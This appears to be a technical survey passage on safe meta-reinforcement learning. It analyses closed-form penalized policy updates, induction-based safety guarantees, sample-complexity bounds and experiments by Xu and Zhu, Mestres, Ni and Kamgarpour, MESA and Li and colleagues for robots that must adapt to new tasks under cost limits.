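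The update makes actions with a high combined advantage more likely and the others less likely. Xu and Zhu write the starting policy as the exponential of a function $f_\phi(s,a)$, divided by a normalizing constant, so the update adds the fraction above to $f_\phi$. With several cost limits, each cost has its own multiplier and penalty weight, and the formula sums over the costs.

A natural-gradient step in CRPO can have a similar form, but it either raises reward or lowers cost. Xu and Zhu's update combines the two aims, with weights that depend on how far the policy's cost is below the limit.

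To find that proportion, the program minimizes the dual function

$$g(\nu)=w\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{(A_R-\nu A_C)/w}\Big]+\nu(1-\gamma)\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big)$$

over $\nu\ge0$. This function is convex, and its slope at any $\nu$ is proportional to the room that the corresponding policy leaves under the penalized constraint. If the policy at $\nu=0$ meets the constraint, the search is over. Otherwise, the program raises $\nu$ until the penalized cost equals $d$. The whole search uses the episodes the program already has, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian method has to run a new policy before each change to its multiplier.

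The table below shows the update in the fast/slow example, starting from $p=0.1$ in both tasks. The weights $\lambda_R=1$ and $\lambda_C=0.5$ are illustrative, and all values are exact. Here, the update adds $(1-\nu c)/w$ to $\theta$, where $c$ is the cost of going fast. The factor $1-\gamma$ is 1 because an episode contains only one decision.

| Steps taken | Cost in A | Multiplier used in A | Cost in B | Multiplier used in B |
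|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | – | 0.100 | – |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.184 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.162 | 0.31 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 1.01 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.198 | 2.10 | 0.200 | 1.00 |

In both tasks, cost rises towards the limit of 0.2 and never exceeds it. In B, the multiplier is positive on the first step, even though the policy is still safe, because a step guided by reward alone would have raised the cost to 0.232. The multiplier then settles at the balancing value of 1 in B, while in A it is still climbing towards 4.

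### Why every step stays safe

The safety guarantee is a proof by induction. Suppose the current policy $\pi$ meets the cost limit.

1. The one-step problem has a solution. Keeping $\pi$ unchanged satisfies the constraint, since the divergence is then zero and the surrogate equals the true cost.
2. The new policy is safe. Its true cost is at most the surrogate plus the surrogate's error. If $\lambda_C\bar D_{KL}$ is at least as large as that error, the constraint keeps the true cost at or below $d$.
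3. The new policy earns at least as much reward. Keeping $\pi$ scores zero in the objective, so the best solution scores zero or more. If $\lambda_R$ is large enough, a score of zero or more means that true reward has not fallen.

The new policy meets the limit, so the same argument applies to the next step. Every adapted policy therefore meets the limit, however many steps the program takes, and errors do not accumulate from one step to the next. The guarantee holds for each task separately, including for the policies that collect data.

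Induction also needs a first case, which is why Xu and Zhu's meta-training requires the starting policy to meet the limit in every task.

### When the starting policy is unsafe

If a new task is more dangerous than the training tasks, the starting policy may exceed the cost limit. The one-step problem can still have a solution. With the same weights as in the table, one step in task B takes the policy from $p=0.35$ to $p=0.149$. This step makes the policy safe but lowers its reward, and the program has already run the unsafe starting policy.

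The problem has no solution from a start at $p=0.5$. Lowering the cost requires a large move, and the penalty on that move offsets the reduction. The lowest penalized cost available is 0.283, above the limit of 0.2. In this example, the problem has a solution only for starts up to $p=0.38$. Starts beyond that would need a separate recovery rule like CPO's.

### How large the penalty weights must be

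In the wet-corridor example, the surrogate underestimated cost by 0.01. The KL divergence between the two policies, summed over expected visits, is about 0.029, so multiplying this sum by any weight above 0.34 would have covered the error.

In a new task, the program cannot calculate the error in advance and has to rely on a worst-case bound. The weights in Xu and Zhu's theorem are

$$\lambda_R=\frac{2\gamma\alpha A_R^{\max}}{1-\gamma},\qquad \lambda_C=\frac{2\gamma\alpha A_C^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

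where $A_R^{\max}$ and $A_C^{\max}$ are the largest reward and cost advantages in absolute value. Apart from $\alpha$, the second weight follows from CPO's analysis. The surrogate's error there grows with the average change in the policy multiplied by the largest expected advantage, which is itself small when the policy changes little. Together they give an error of at most $2\gamma A_C^{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest KL divergence in any state.

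The penalty, however, contains the average divergence. A policy can change a lot in a state it rarely visits and barely affect the average. The constant $\alpha$ presumably makes up for this difference. If so, it is at least 1 and could be much larger.

For $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha=1$ and maximum advantages of 1, the formulas give $\lambda_R=198$ and $\lambda_C=19{,}800$. Their effect on the step is easiest to see in the log-odds of two actions, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. One update changes the log-odds by the difference between the actions' combined advantages, divided by $w$. That difference is at most $2A_R^{\max}+2\nu A_C^{\max}$. Inserting the two weights into $w$ shows that a single step can change the log-odds by at most

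$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\alpha\gamma}.$$

The scale of the rewards and costs cancels out, and so does the multiplier. The theoretical weights therefore limit how fast the policy adapts in every task, whether or not it is near its cost limit. The table shows how this affects a choice between two actions, with $\alpha=1$.

| Discount factor | Largest change in log-odds per step | Highest probability after 15 steps from 0.5 | Fewest steps from 0.2 to 0.8 |
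|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | Almost 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.84 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.54 | 275 |
| 0.995 | 0.0050 | 0.52 | 552 |

At $\gamma=0.99$, the KL divergence of one step is at most about $1.3\times10^{-5}$, nearly 800 times smaller than the $\delta=0.01$ that Achiam and colleagues allowed CPO. It is still far larger than the $5\times10^{-9}$ needed to reduce the worst-case excess in CPO's bound to 1. The penalized update doesn't need a KL divergence that small because its error estimate shrinks faster as the step gets smaller.

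Xu and Zhu's test plots follow adaptation for 15 steps. If their discount factor was close to 0.99, as is common for simulated robots, weights as large as the theory requires would have left the policies almost unchanged over those steps. The experiments very probably used much smaller weights. That is reasonable because worst-case bounds are usually pessimistic, but the proof then no longer guarantees safety, which depends on how well the weights were tuned.

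### What happens when advantages are estimates

The induction also requires exact values for the current policy's cost and advantages in the new task. Long episodes magnify errors in the advantages, because the surrogate multiplies the average advantage by $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, underestimating the cost advantage of the new actions by 0.01 on average lowers the predicted cost by 1.

Errors in measured cost can push a policy over the limit even without a long horizon. Suppose the program has taken one safe step in task B and now runs a policy with $p=0.184$. In 20 episodes, it has a 26% chance of going fast at most twice. If it goes fast twice, its measured cost is 0.10, which is well under the limit. With the illustrative weights, the update then produces a policy with $p=0.27$, about 36% over the limit. The penalty does not prevent this because it covers only the error from moving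 the policy, not the error from too few episodes.

A realistic guarantee would have to hold with high probability, like the one Mestres and colleagues prove for their own update. But that probability applies to a single update, and an induction works only if every update succeeds. If each of 15 steps has an independent 5% chance of producing an unsafe policy, the chance that at least one does is 54%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a failure rate of about 0.3% per step, and therefore more episodes per step.

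### When a network cannot represent the solution

The closed form gives a probability for every action in every state. A table can store these probabilities exactly, but a neural network with fixed layers usually cannot, because it may not be able to produce the sum of the old function $f_\phi$ and the estimated advantages.

One way around this is to keep the old network and add the advantage estimates to its output. The first adapted policy then consists of $f_\phi$ and two more networks, one for reward and one for cost, and each further step adds another pair. Another way is to fit a new policy network to the closed-form solution. The fitted policy differs slightly from the solution, and the one-step problem doesn't bound how much that difference affects cost.

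The update is also harder to use with continuous actions, such as motor torques. Robot policies usually draw actions from a normal distribution. Multiplying this distribution by the exponential of an arbitrary advantage function gives a distribution that is generally not normal and can be hard to sample from. The new distribution is normal if the combined advantage is a quadratic function of the action and the product can be normalized, but real advantages rarely have that shape.

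Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, credit Xu and Zhu with an anytime safety guarantee but criticize this family of methods as inefficient for complex control. They attribute the inefficiency to computationally heavy inner-loop optimization and the need for fresh data from each policy. The closed-form update resolves much of the first problem but not the second, since every step needs the cost and advantages of the policy from the previous step.

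Li and colleagues also object that limits on expected cost allow violations in particular states. They instead estimate the probability that the program never enters an unsafe state. Xu and Zhu's guarantee does not address this probability.

### Meta-training with a limit in every task

If $\phi_i(\theta)$ is the result of one closed-form step in task $i$, Xu and Zhu's outer loop solves

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_i\big[J_{R,i}(\phi_i(\theta))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C,i}(\theta)\le d_i+\delta\quad\text{for every task } i.$$

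The adapted policies need no separate constraint, because the induction shows that they are safe. In the fast/slow example, a zero allowance ($\delta=0$) would have blocked the outer update that made Meta-CPO's starting policy unsafe in task B.

A constraint for every task is awkward when there are thousands of tasks, or infinitely many. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, Xu and Zhu use the gradient from the task in which the current policy exceeds its limit by the most. In the left/right example, a starting policy might go left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.2, under a limit of 0.1. Task L has the larger excess, so the first updates make going left less likely. Once the two probabilities are about equal, the updates alternate between the tasks until both limits hold.

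The method can respond only to tasks that have appeared in training. If one task in a thousand is unusually dangerous, a training set of 500 tasks has a 61% chance of containing no such task.

#### Why no Hessian is needed

MAML's inner step adds a gradient to the parameters, so differentiating the step produces second derivatives. The closed-form step adds advantage values instead of a gradient, so differentiating it produces only first derivatives.

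The logarithm of the adapted policy makes this explicit:

$$\log\pi'(a\mid s)=f_\phi(s,a)+\frac{A_R(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{w}-\log Z(s),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivative of $f_\phi$ comes from ordinary backpropagation. The advantages depend on the starting policy as well, but the derivative of an expected future reward or cost is a policy gradient, which the program can estimate from episodes. The multiplier depends on the starting policy through one scalar equation for each binding cost limit. Meta-CPO, in contrast, has to solve a linear system about as large as the number of policy parameters for each inner step.

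The closed form also has a better-behaved derivative near the limit. In task B, a CPO step from $p=0.15$ had a derivative of −0.27, so a slightly higher start led to a lower adapted $p$. For the penalized step from $p=0.1$, where the constraint also binds, the derivative is 0.21. It falls towards zero as the start approaches the limit but stays positive for every safe start. The derivative still jumps where the constraint begins to bind, but an outer loop that ignored the derivative would at least move in the right direction here.

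### The trade between safety and near-optimality

Safety alone is easy to guarantee if the policy may be useless, so Xu and Zhu also bound how much reward the adapted policies give up. Their comparison uses a policy $\pi^*_{i,\epsilon}$, which has the highest reward in task $i$ among policies with a cost of at most $d_i-\epsilon$. The user can choose $\epsilon$ between 0 and

$$G=\frac{4\gamma\alpha A_C^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R,$$

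where $R$ measures how widely the tasks differ. The allowance for the starting policy is then $\delta=G-\epsilon$. For the best starting policy under that allowance, the theorem states that one step of adaptation achieves

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[J_{R,i}(\phi_i)\big]\ge\mathbb{E}_i\big[J_{R,i}(\pi^*_{i,\epsilon})\big]-\frac{4\gamma\alpha A_R^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon,\qquad J_{C,i}(\phi_i)\le d_i+G-\epsilon\;\text{ for every task } i.$$

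The second measure of task differences, $\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon$, affects only average reward. The cost limit holds in each task, but the reward bound holds only on average, so the reward in a particular task may be far below that of its comparison policy.

The factor of 4 comes from the penalty weights. The reward comparison works only if the comparison policy is feasible for the one-step problem. The surrogate may overestimate that policy's cost by up to $\lambda_C$ times its divergence from the starting policy, and the penalty adds the same amount. The constraint must have room for both, which doubles the 2 in $\lambda_C$ to 4. In this argument, $R$ acts as the largest divergence between the starting policy and the comparison policies, and $\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon$ as the average.

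For example, if $\gamma=0.9$, the cost limit is 3, the maximum advantages are 1, $\alpha=1$ and $R=0.005$, then $G=360\times0.005=1.8$. This value of $R$ is the KL divergence between taking one of two actions with probability 0.55 and taking it with probability 0.5, so the tasks are very similar.

| Allowance $\delta$ | Highest cost allowed by the theorem | Cost limit of the comparison policy |
|---|---|---|
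| 0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

With no allowance, the comparison policy may use only 40% of the permitted cost. With the full allowance, the adapted policy's cost may exceed the limit by 60%. The two columns always differ by 1.8. The user decides whether to give up safety or reward to cover that difference, but only more similar tasks or a shorter horizon can reduce it.

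At $\gamma=0.99$, the same tasks give $G=198$. With step costs of at most 1, that is nearly twice the largest possible cost of an episode, so the full allowance permits every policy. In the strict version, safety still holds, but the reward bound is uninformative because its comparison policy would need a negative expected cost, which is impossible when costs are never negative.

The theorem covers a single step, which changes the policy very little under the theoretical weights. If the adapted policy is near-optimal, it must therefore be mostly because the starting policy was already close to the best policy for every task. Later steps cannot lower reward, but the theorem does not establish how quickly they raise it.

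### Comparison with other meta-learning methods

Xu and Zhu tested the method in six simulated robot environments. The robot has to move in a required way in three of them (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper) and avoid collisions in the other three (Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle). Khattar and colleagues, as well as Cho and Sun, tested their own methods in some of the same environments, so the selection does not obviously favor the new method.

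Xu and Zhu compared their method with Meta-CPO, Meta-CRPO and a version of MAML that subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward. They measured each method's average reward over the test tasks and its highest cost in any of them. They report that their method earned higher reward than existing methods and strictly complied with the cost limits.

The highest cost is a demanding measure because each task's cost is estimated from a limited number of episodes, and the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. A highest-cost curve that stays below the limit is therefore better evidence of safety than the average-cost curves for Meta-CPO and C-MAML. But a test set of 20 tasks, for example, has a 36% chance of including none of the most dangerous 5% of tasks.

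The plots for Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle show policies after one step of adaptation, over 300 and 500 meta-training iterations respectively. They give little information about the starting policy, whose safety the method depends on. The new method also differs from Meta-CPO in both its inner step and its starting policy, which is trained to be safe in every task. If it has fewer violations than Meta-CPO, the safer start may account for much of the difference. Giving Meta-CPO the same starting policy would show how much the closed-form step contributes.

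#### Savings in computation

Xu and Zhu report training up to 70% faster and testing up to 50% faster than with competing methods. If 70% faster means 70% less time, a training iteration that takes 10 seconds with a competing method could take as little as 3.

The training times are per iteration, so the total time saved also depends on how many iterations each method needs. The closed form plausibly saves time by avoiding both Meta-CPO's differentiable solver and MAML's second derivatives, but the overall figure does not separate the two effects.

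Faster testing matters less on a physical robot. If each step needs 20 episodes of 30 seconds, collecting the data takes ten minutes, so halving a few seconds of computation makes no practical difference. Fewer episodes would help much more, but the closed form does not by itself reduce their number.

#### An independent test from a common safe start

Ni and Kamgarpour compared their own method with Xu and Zhu's and with two methods that have no training phase, DOPE+ and LB-SGD. All four started from the same safe policy, so none had the advantage of a better-trained start. The program had to cross a grid of 49 squares to reach a goal while limiting its time in dangerous squares, which each had a cost of 10. The discount factor was 0.9 and the cost limit was 1.5.

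All four methods stayed safe while adapting to ten random tasks. This supports the induction argument, since Xu and Zhu's update stayed within the limit in someone else's implementation. But the curves show cost averaged over the ten tasks, so a small violation on one task might not show.

The methods differed in how quickly they learned. Ni and Kamgarpour measured the total reward each method lost during adaptation, compared with the best safe policy. Their method lost about half as much as the best of the other three. It first identifies which of the training tasks the new task resembles, whereas Xu and Zhu's method improves the starting policy step by step.

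## Learning the new task's costs from few episodes

The closed-form update stays safe only if it uses the current policy's true cost and advantages in the new task. A real robot has to estimate both from a few episodes, and an unsafe policy does damage during those episodes.

### How many episodes a cost estimate needs

Suppose the cost of an episode always lies between 0 and $R$, and the program runs the same policy for $n$ independent episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

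$$\text{true mean cost}\;\le\;\text{measured mean cost}+R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If $R=50$, bringing the last term down to 5 at 95% confidence takes 150 episodes. Keeping that confidence for the policies of five inner steps together is possible with a 1% chance of error for each, which takes 231 episodes per step, or 1,155 in all. Covering more policies increases the episodes needed per policy only slowly, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm, but reducing the term from 5 to 2.5 quadruples the number of episodes.

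With the 20 episodes per step that Finn and colleagues used in their simplest test, the last term is 13.7. Under a cost limit of 25, a policy would pass only with a measured cost of 11.3 or less. Under a limit of 10, no policy could pass, even if all 20 episodes had zero cost.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest spread of costs that the range permits. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual spread and would require only 26 episodes if the program knew that the standard deviation was 5. In a new task, the program has to estimate the spread too, and a small sample easily misses rare accidents. If one episode in 50 costs 50 and the rest cost nothing, there is a 59% chance that 26 episodes will include no accidents.

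### Judging a policy before it runs

These episodes count as evidence only about the policy used to run them. If that policy is unsafe, the program may run it 150 times before detecting the problem. To prevent this, the program must check that each new policy is safe before running it.

One way to learn the new task's costs from few episodes is to reuse the previous policy's episodes, weighting each by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it. This works well when episodes are short. In the fast/slow example, raising $p$ from 0.151 to 0.207 gives each fast episode a weight of 1.37. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 1.9 times as many episodes, because the required number grows with the square of the largest weighted cost.

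An episode's weight is the product of its actions' weights, so it can grow large in a long episode. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the old policy to take each of 100 actions, the episode's weight is about 130, and the number of episodes needed rises from 150 to 2.6 million. CPO's surrogate avoids this product by weighting each action separately, but it ignores that the new policy visits different states.

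The alternative is to leave a safety margin. The program measures how far the current policy's cost is below the limit, then takes a step small enough to stay below it even if the measurements are somewhat wrong.

### Safe gradient flow

Mestres and colleagues developed this approach for training on a single task, without meta-learning. Their algorithm, reinforcement learning-based safe gradient flow (RL-SGF), uses the quadratic safety term described earlier. In CPO's notation, where $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost and $u$ is the excess over the limit, each step $x$ solves

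$$\max_x\; g^\top x-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2h}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha h\,u+b^\top x+\frac{\|x\|^2}{2h}\le0.$$

The step size is set by $h$, which must be small enough for the quadratic term to bound the effect of the cost's curvature. The product $\alpha h$, which is less than 1, sets how much of the gap between the current cost and the limit one step may use. With $\alpha h=0.5$ and exact measurements, each step leaves at least half of that gap.

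The problem is convex and has a closed-form solution. When the cost constraint binds, the step is

$$x=\frac{h}{1+\nu}\,(g-\nu b),$$

where the program calculates the multiplier $\nu$ afresh each time. A higher multiplier also shortens the step, much like the step-size rule that Chen and colleagues derived for Lagrangian methods.

#### Episodes per step

The unused room is what protects the policy from estimation errors. If the measured cost is wrong by at most $M$ and the measured cost gradient by a vector of length at most $M$, the predicted cost after the step is wrong by at most $M(1+\|x\|)$. The new policy is therefore safe if

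$$M\le\frac{(1-\alpha h)\,|\hat u|+\tfrac12\big(\tfrac1h-\ell\big)\|x\|^2}{1+\|x\|},$$

where $\hat u$ is the measured value of $u$, which is negative for a policy that appears safe, and $\ell$ bounds the curvature of the cost. Mestres and colleagues prove that the next policy is safe with probability at least $1-2\delta$ if the number of episodes exceeds both

$$\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{M^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2D\sigma_g^2\ln(D/\delta)}{M^2},$$

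with $M$ at its largest permitted value. Here $\sigma$ bounds the excess cost of one episode in absolute value, $\sigma_g$ bounds each entry of one episode's gradient estimate, and $D$ is the number of parameters.

The table applies these formulas to task B of the fast/slow example, where the limit is 0.2, with $h=10$, $\alpha h=0.5$ and a 95% guarantee for each step. Its values are for the case where the estimates equal the true values.

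| Step | Cost before | Cost after | Episodes required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.148 | 3,900 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.174 | 9,800 |
| 3 | 0.174 | 0.187 | 32,000 |

Each step uses about half of the remaining room under the cost limit, so the next step needs a more accurate estimate and gains less reward. This policy has a single parameter. For a neural network, the requirement on the gradient grows slightly faster than the number of parameters.

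The program cannot calculate the required number of episodes in advance, because $M$ depends on the estimates, so it collects a batch, checks whether it is large enough, and collects more if not. Repeated checks give misleading data more chances to pass, so a careful implementation would divide $\delta$ among the checks. The guarantee can also cover a step from a policy slightly over the limit, but not from one far over it.

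#### The navigation example

Mestres and colleagues tested RL-SGF on a simulated robot that had to reach a target among five obstacles. A point robot started with a safe policy and used 100 episodes per update. A wheeled robot started with a random policy, which was usually unsafe, and used 200. The table shows the share of policies whose measured cost was within the limit, averaged over five random seeds.

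| Method | Point robot | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | 99.83% |
| CPO | 99.88% | 99.72% |
| Lagrangian, initial multiplier 4 | 85.37% | 83.28% |
| Lagrangian, initial multiplier 0 | 26.68% | 2.17% |

CPO was almost as safe as RL-SGF, but RL-SGF earned the most reward on both robots. On the point robot, fewer than 0.4% of policies were unsafe even with 10 episodes per update, and none were unsafe with 400.

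The theorem requires far more data than the 100 episodes used in the experiment. For a small update of the point robot's policy, meeting the condition on measured cost alone would take roughly 290,000 episodes at 95% confidence, even with the largest margin this cost function allows. Mestres and colleagues suspect that their bounds are conservative here, and the results support this. However, only the experiment supports the claim of safety with 100 episodes.

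Meeting the cost limit also doesn't guarantee that collisions are rare. Without discounting, the limit keeps the probability of a collision during an episode below $\beta T$, where $T=50$ is the horizon and $\beta$ is a constant in the cost function. For the point robot, $\beta=0.01$, so a policy that meets the limit could still collide in up to half of its episodes. For the wheeled robot, $\beta=0.05$, so the bound is 250% and doesn't restrict the collision probability at all.

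### Recognizing the task from earlier training

Safe gradient flow has to learn all its costs in the new task. Ni and Kamgarpour (ICML 2026) instead do most of the estimation in a simulator, so the test episodes are needed only to identify which of the training tasks the new task resembles.

Training has three parts:

1. Sample many tasks and reduce them to a smaller set, so that almost any new task is close to a member of the set. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference in their rewards, costs, starting states or transition probabilities.
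2. For each task in the set, compute a nearly optimal policy and record its expected reward and cost.
3. Compute one policy that is safe in every task in the set, and record its reward and cost in each.

In the unknown test task, the program proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the policy with the highest recorded reward as the candidate.
2. Run the safe policy alone and compare its average reward and cost with the values recorded for the candidate's task.
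3. If either differs by more than chance and training error can explain, discard the candidate and choose the next one.
4. If they agree for long enough, run a mixture that uses the candidate in a small share of episodes and the safe policy in the rest.
5. Keep comparing the mixture's results with its predicted values, and raise the candidate's share as long as they agree.

The program starts with the candidate that has the highest recorded reward, so it never keeps a poor policy while a better one might fit the task. A candidate whose task is not the true one is kept only if its predictions remain accurate, and in that case it does earn the high reward.

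#### Why the safe policy needs room to spare

Ni and Kamgarpour assume that a single policy is safe for every task with a positive margin $\xi$, which is a stronger form of Slater's condition. The usual form requires only that each task have some policy whose cost is strictly below the limit.

The safe policy's margin below the cost limit lets the program try the candidate. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, each step's cost can differ from its allowance by at most 1, and the margin is 1. If training errors are negligible, the candidate's initial share is $1/(1+20)$, or about 5%, which keeps the mixture within the limit even if the candidate has the highest possible cost. Each later increase multiplies the odds of running the candidate by 1.5, so its share passes 50% after eight increases and 95% after fifteen. With no margin, the initial share would be zero and the program would run the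 safe policy forever.

The margin also determines how accurate training must be. At a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires the set to represent new tasks to within a distance $\varepsilon$ of at most $\xi/1{,}538$.

In the fast/slow example, suppose the safe policy goes fast with probability 0.1. Its cost is 0.025 in task A and 0.1 in task B. The program's first candidate is A's best policy, which earns 0.8. If the task is B, the safe policy's average cost will not match the prediction for A. With $\delta=0.01$ and a limit of 100,000 episodes, the program needs about 6,200 episodes to establish the mismatch. It would need 18,300 matching episodes before giving A's policy any share, so it discards this dangerous policy without running it.

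The algorithm compares only averages, so it works even when the tasks can't be told apart from any single episode. But it wastes data when one episode is enough, as a single fast episode would have been here.

#### The sample bound and its match

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs meets the cost limit. To return a feasible policy whose reward is within about $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's, it needs at most

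$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{\mathcal C}{\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}\right)$$

samples from the test task. The notation $\tilde{\mathcal O}$ hides constants and logarithms. From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward. The number $\mathcal C$ is how many representative tasks it takes for a new task to lie within a distance of $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$ of one of them, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The distance has to be much smaller than $\varepsilon$ because small errors in a task's description add up over a long episode.

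Among the bounds they cite for methods without a training phase, the best comparable one is for DOPE+. It has $|S|^2|A|/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $\mathcal C$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid of 49 squares with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this term is about 96,000. If the tasks differ only in how often a random move replaces the intended one, and this noise level is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, then $\mathcal C$ is about 19,000 for $\xi=\varepsilon=0.1$. If we ignore the hidden factors, training reduces the number of samples about fivefold.

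A second parameter that varies just as widely would raise $\mathcal C$ to around 350 million, making the bound far worse than it is without training. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training helps little when tasks are spread evenly over many dimensions. The method is better suited to tasks that cluster closely or differ in only one or two ways.

Training also requires a great deal of simulation. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-26\delta-9\delta\ln\mathcal C'$, where $\mathcal C'$ is the number of representative tasks at the accuracy used in training. Even if $\mathcal C'$ is only 10, a 95% guarantee requires $\delta\approx0.001$, and the algorithm then begins by sampling about 41 million tasks.

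For some task distributions, no algorithm can succeed with fewer samples, apart from logarithmic factors. This matching lower bound, whose dependence on $\xi$ was described earlier, holds even for an algorithm that may test any action in any state of the new task and only has to return a safe policy at the end. Staying safe throughout learning therefore adds little to the number of samples needed for those distributions. Easier families, such as tasks A and B, may need far fewer samples than the bound.

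#### An easy case for the method

In the gridworld experiment described earlier, the best route depends on the noise level. With little noise, the best route is a short one through a column between dangerous squares. As noise increases, random moves make that route too risky, and the best policy takes a longer route along the edge of the grid.

Tasks that differ only in their noise level suit the method well. Comparing noise levels gives the distance between two tasks, and solving a linear program gives the best policy for each. The noise levels also clustered around 0.3, well below the 0.5 for which the starting policy was designed, so the starting policy had a safety margin in most test tasks. The experiment agrees with the theory but provides no evidence about robots whose friction, load and surroundings all change at once.

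### Does the criticism of earlier guarantees hold?

Cho and Sun's guarantee does not cover exploration in the test task, as Ni and Kamgarpour point out. Before each inner step, Meta-CPO runs the current policy without establishing that it is safe. Cho and Sun also acknowledge that an update may violate the cost limit and add a line search to correct it. Their pseudocode ends with the trained starting policy and leaves out the test phase.

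The procedure in Xu and Zhu's conference slides adapts the starting policy to a new task without a model of that task. Only their proof requires exact costs and advantages, which is less than knowing the whole task. But a program with 20 episodes doesn't know even these, so the objection that Xu and Zhu assume a known test task still holds in practice.

Ni and Kamgarpour instead assume that the test task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks and that the simulator reproduces that distribution accurately. If a real floor is more slippery than any in the simulator, the recorded costs may be wrong and the "safe" policy may be unsafe from its first episode. They leave such shifts to future work.

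### Learning from recorded accidents

*MESA* (meta-learning for safe adaptation) avoids some exploration by learning from recorded data. It applies MAML to a safety critic rather than to the policy. The critic is a network that predicts the discounted probability of a future violation.

The critic first trains on recordings from several environments with different dynamics, then adapts to the new environment with a few gradient steps on a small dataset from it. The program then learns its task there while the critic predicts the risk of every proposed action. If the predicted risk is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over. Both the critic and the recovery policy continue to learn from new experience.

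In simulations, the method reduced violations in unseen environments by up to half, with similar task performance. The gain was clearest for a cheetah and a four-legged ant that had each lost power in a joint. In two navigation problems, a critic trained on all the data together did nearly as well. The developers suggest that safe behavior in these problems hardly depended on the dynamics, so there was little to adapt to. Meta-learning also helped less in Meta-SRL's experiments when the tasks were similar.

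Collecting the small dataset can itself cause violations. For the cheetah, a random policy collected 40,000 time steps in the test environment, including about 2,400 violations. A quarter of that data, equivalent to ten episodes, gave nearly the same performance, but at the same rate it would still contain about 600 violations. Performance fell noticeably with an eighth of the data.

*MESA* makes sense when accident records already exist, for example from earlier robots with the same fault. If a robot has to produce the data itself, the violations still occur, but before learning officially begins. The method also provides no bound on the number of later violations.

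### Safety as a function of belief

In Li and colleagues' method, the program learns during training what to infer from each new observation. During testing, instead of adapting the network's parameters by gradient steps, it keeps them fixed and updates a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible task. An action's safety then depends on both the physical state and the belief. Driving fast across a floor may be acceptable if the program is 99% sure that the floor is dry, but not if it is 60% sure.

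Let $x$ be the state, $b$ the belief and $a$ an action. The safety value is the probability that the program never enters an unsafe state after taking that action. It satisfies

$$Q_h(x,b,a)=g(x,b)\;\mathbb E\big[V_h(x',b')\big],$$

where $g$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise, and $V_h$ is the safety value at the next state $x'$ and updated belief $b'$. Bayes' rule gives the new belief from the reward, state and safety signal that follow the action.

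This equation does not determine a unique value, so Li and colleagues add a discount factor. The discounted value is the probability of staying safe if the episode has a fixed chance of ending after every step. With a factor of 0.99, the episode lasts 100 steps on average.

Computing exact beliefs is impractical for complex robots, so a neural network summarizes past observations instead. Before each action, a safety filter checks the estimated safety value. If the value is below $1-\delta$, for a small $\delta$, a second policy trained only for safety chooses the action. The filter is only as reliable as the learned value, and the theorems about exact beliefs do not bound the error in that value.

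Even a perfect filter can stop the program from learning. In the left/right example, both moves start with a safety value of 0.5, so any strict threshold makes the program wait forever, just as a cost limit of zero did.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cheetah with a speed limit. In one set of tasks, the robot had to run forwards or backwards. In the other, which had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 while staying at or below 1.5. Over three random seeds, the method had almost no violations and earned competitive reward. A belief-based method with a Lagrange multiplier had fewer violations than one that ignored safety, but its violations were still not close to zero.

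In both sets, however, only the reward changed between tasks. The speed limit and the robot's dynamics stayed the same, so the probability of staying under the limit did not depend on the task. The experiments show that the filter can enforce a fixed limit while the program learns its goal, but they do not test the case that motivates the theory, in which the program has not yet learned what is dangerous.

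They also contain no comparison with the methods of Khattar and colleagues, Cho and Sun, or Xu and Zhu. Li and colleagues left these methods out because they could not get satisfactory performance from them with the interaction available. They suggest that the methods may need too much data, which would be a serious weakness for fast adaptation, but without published results readers cannot rule out poor tuning.
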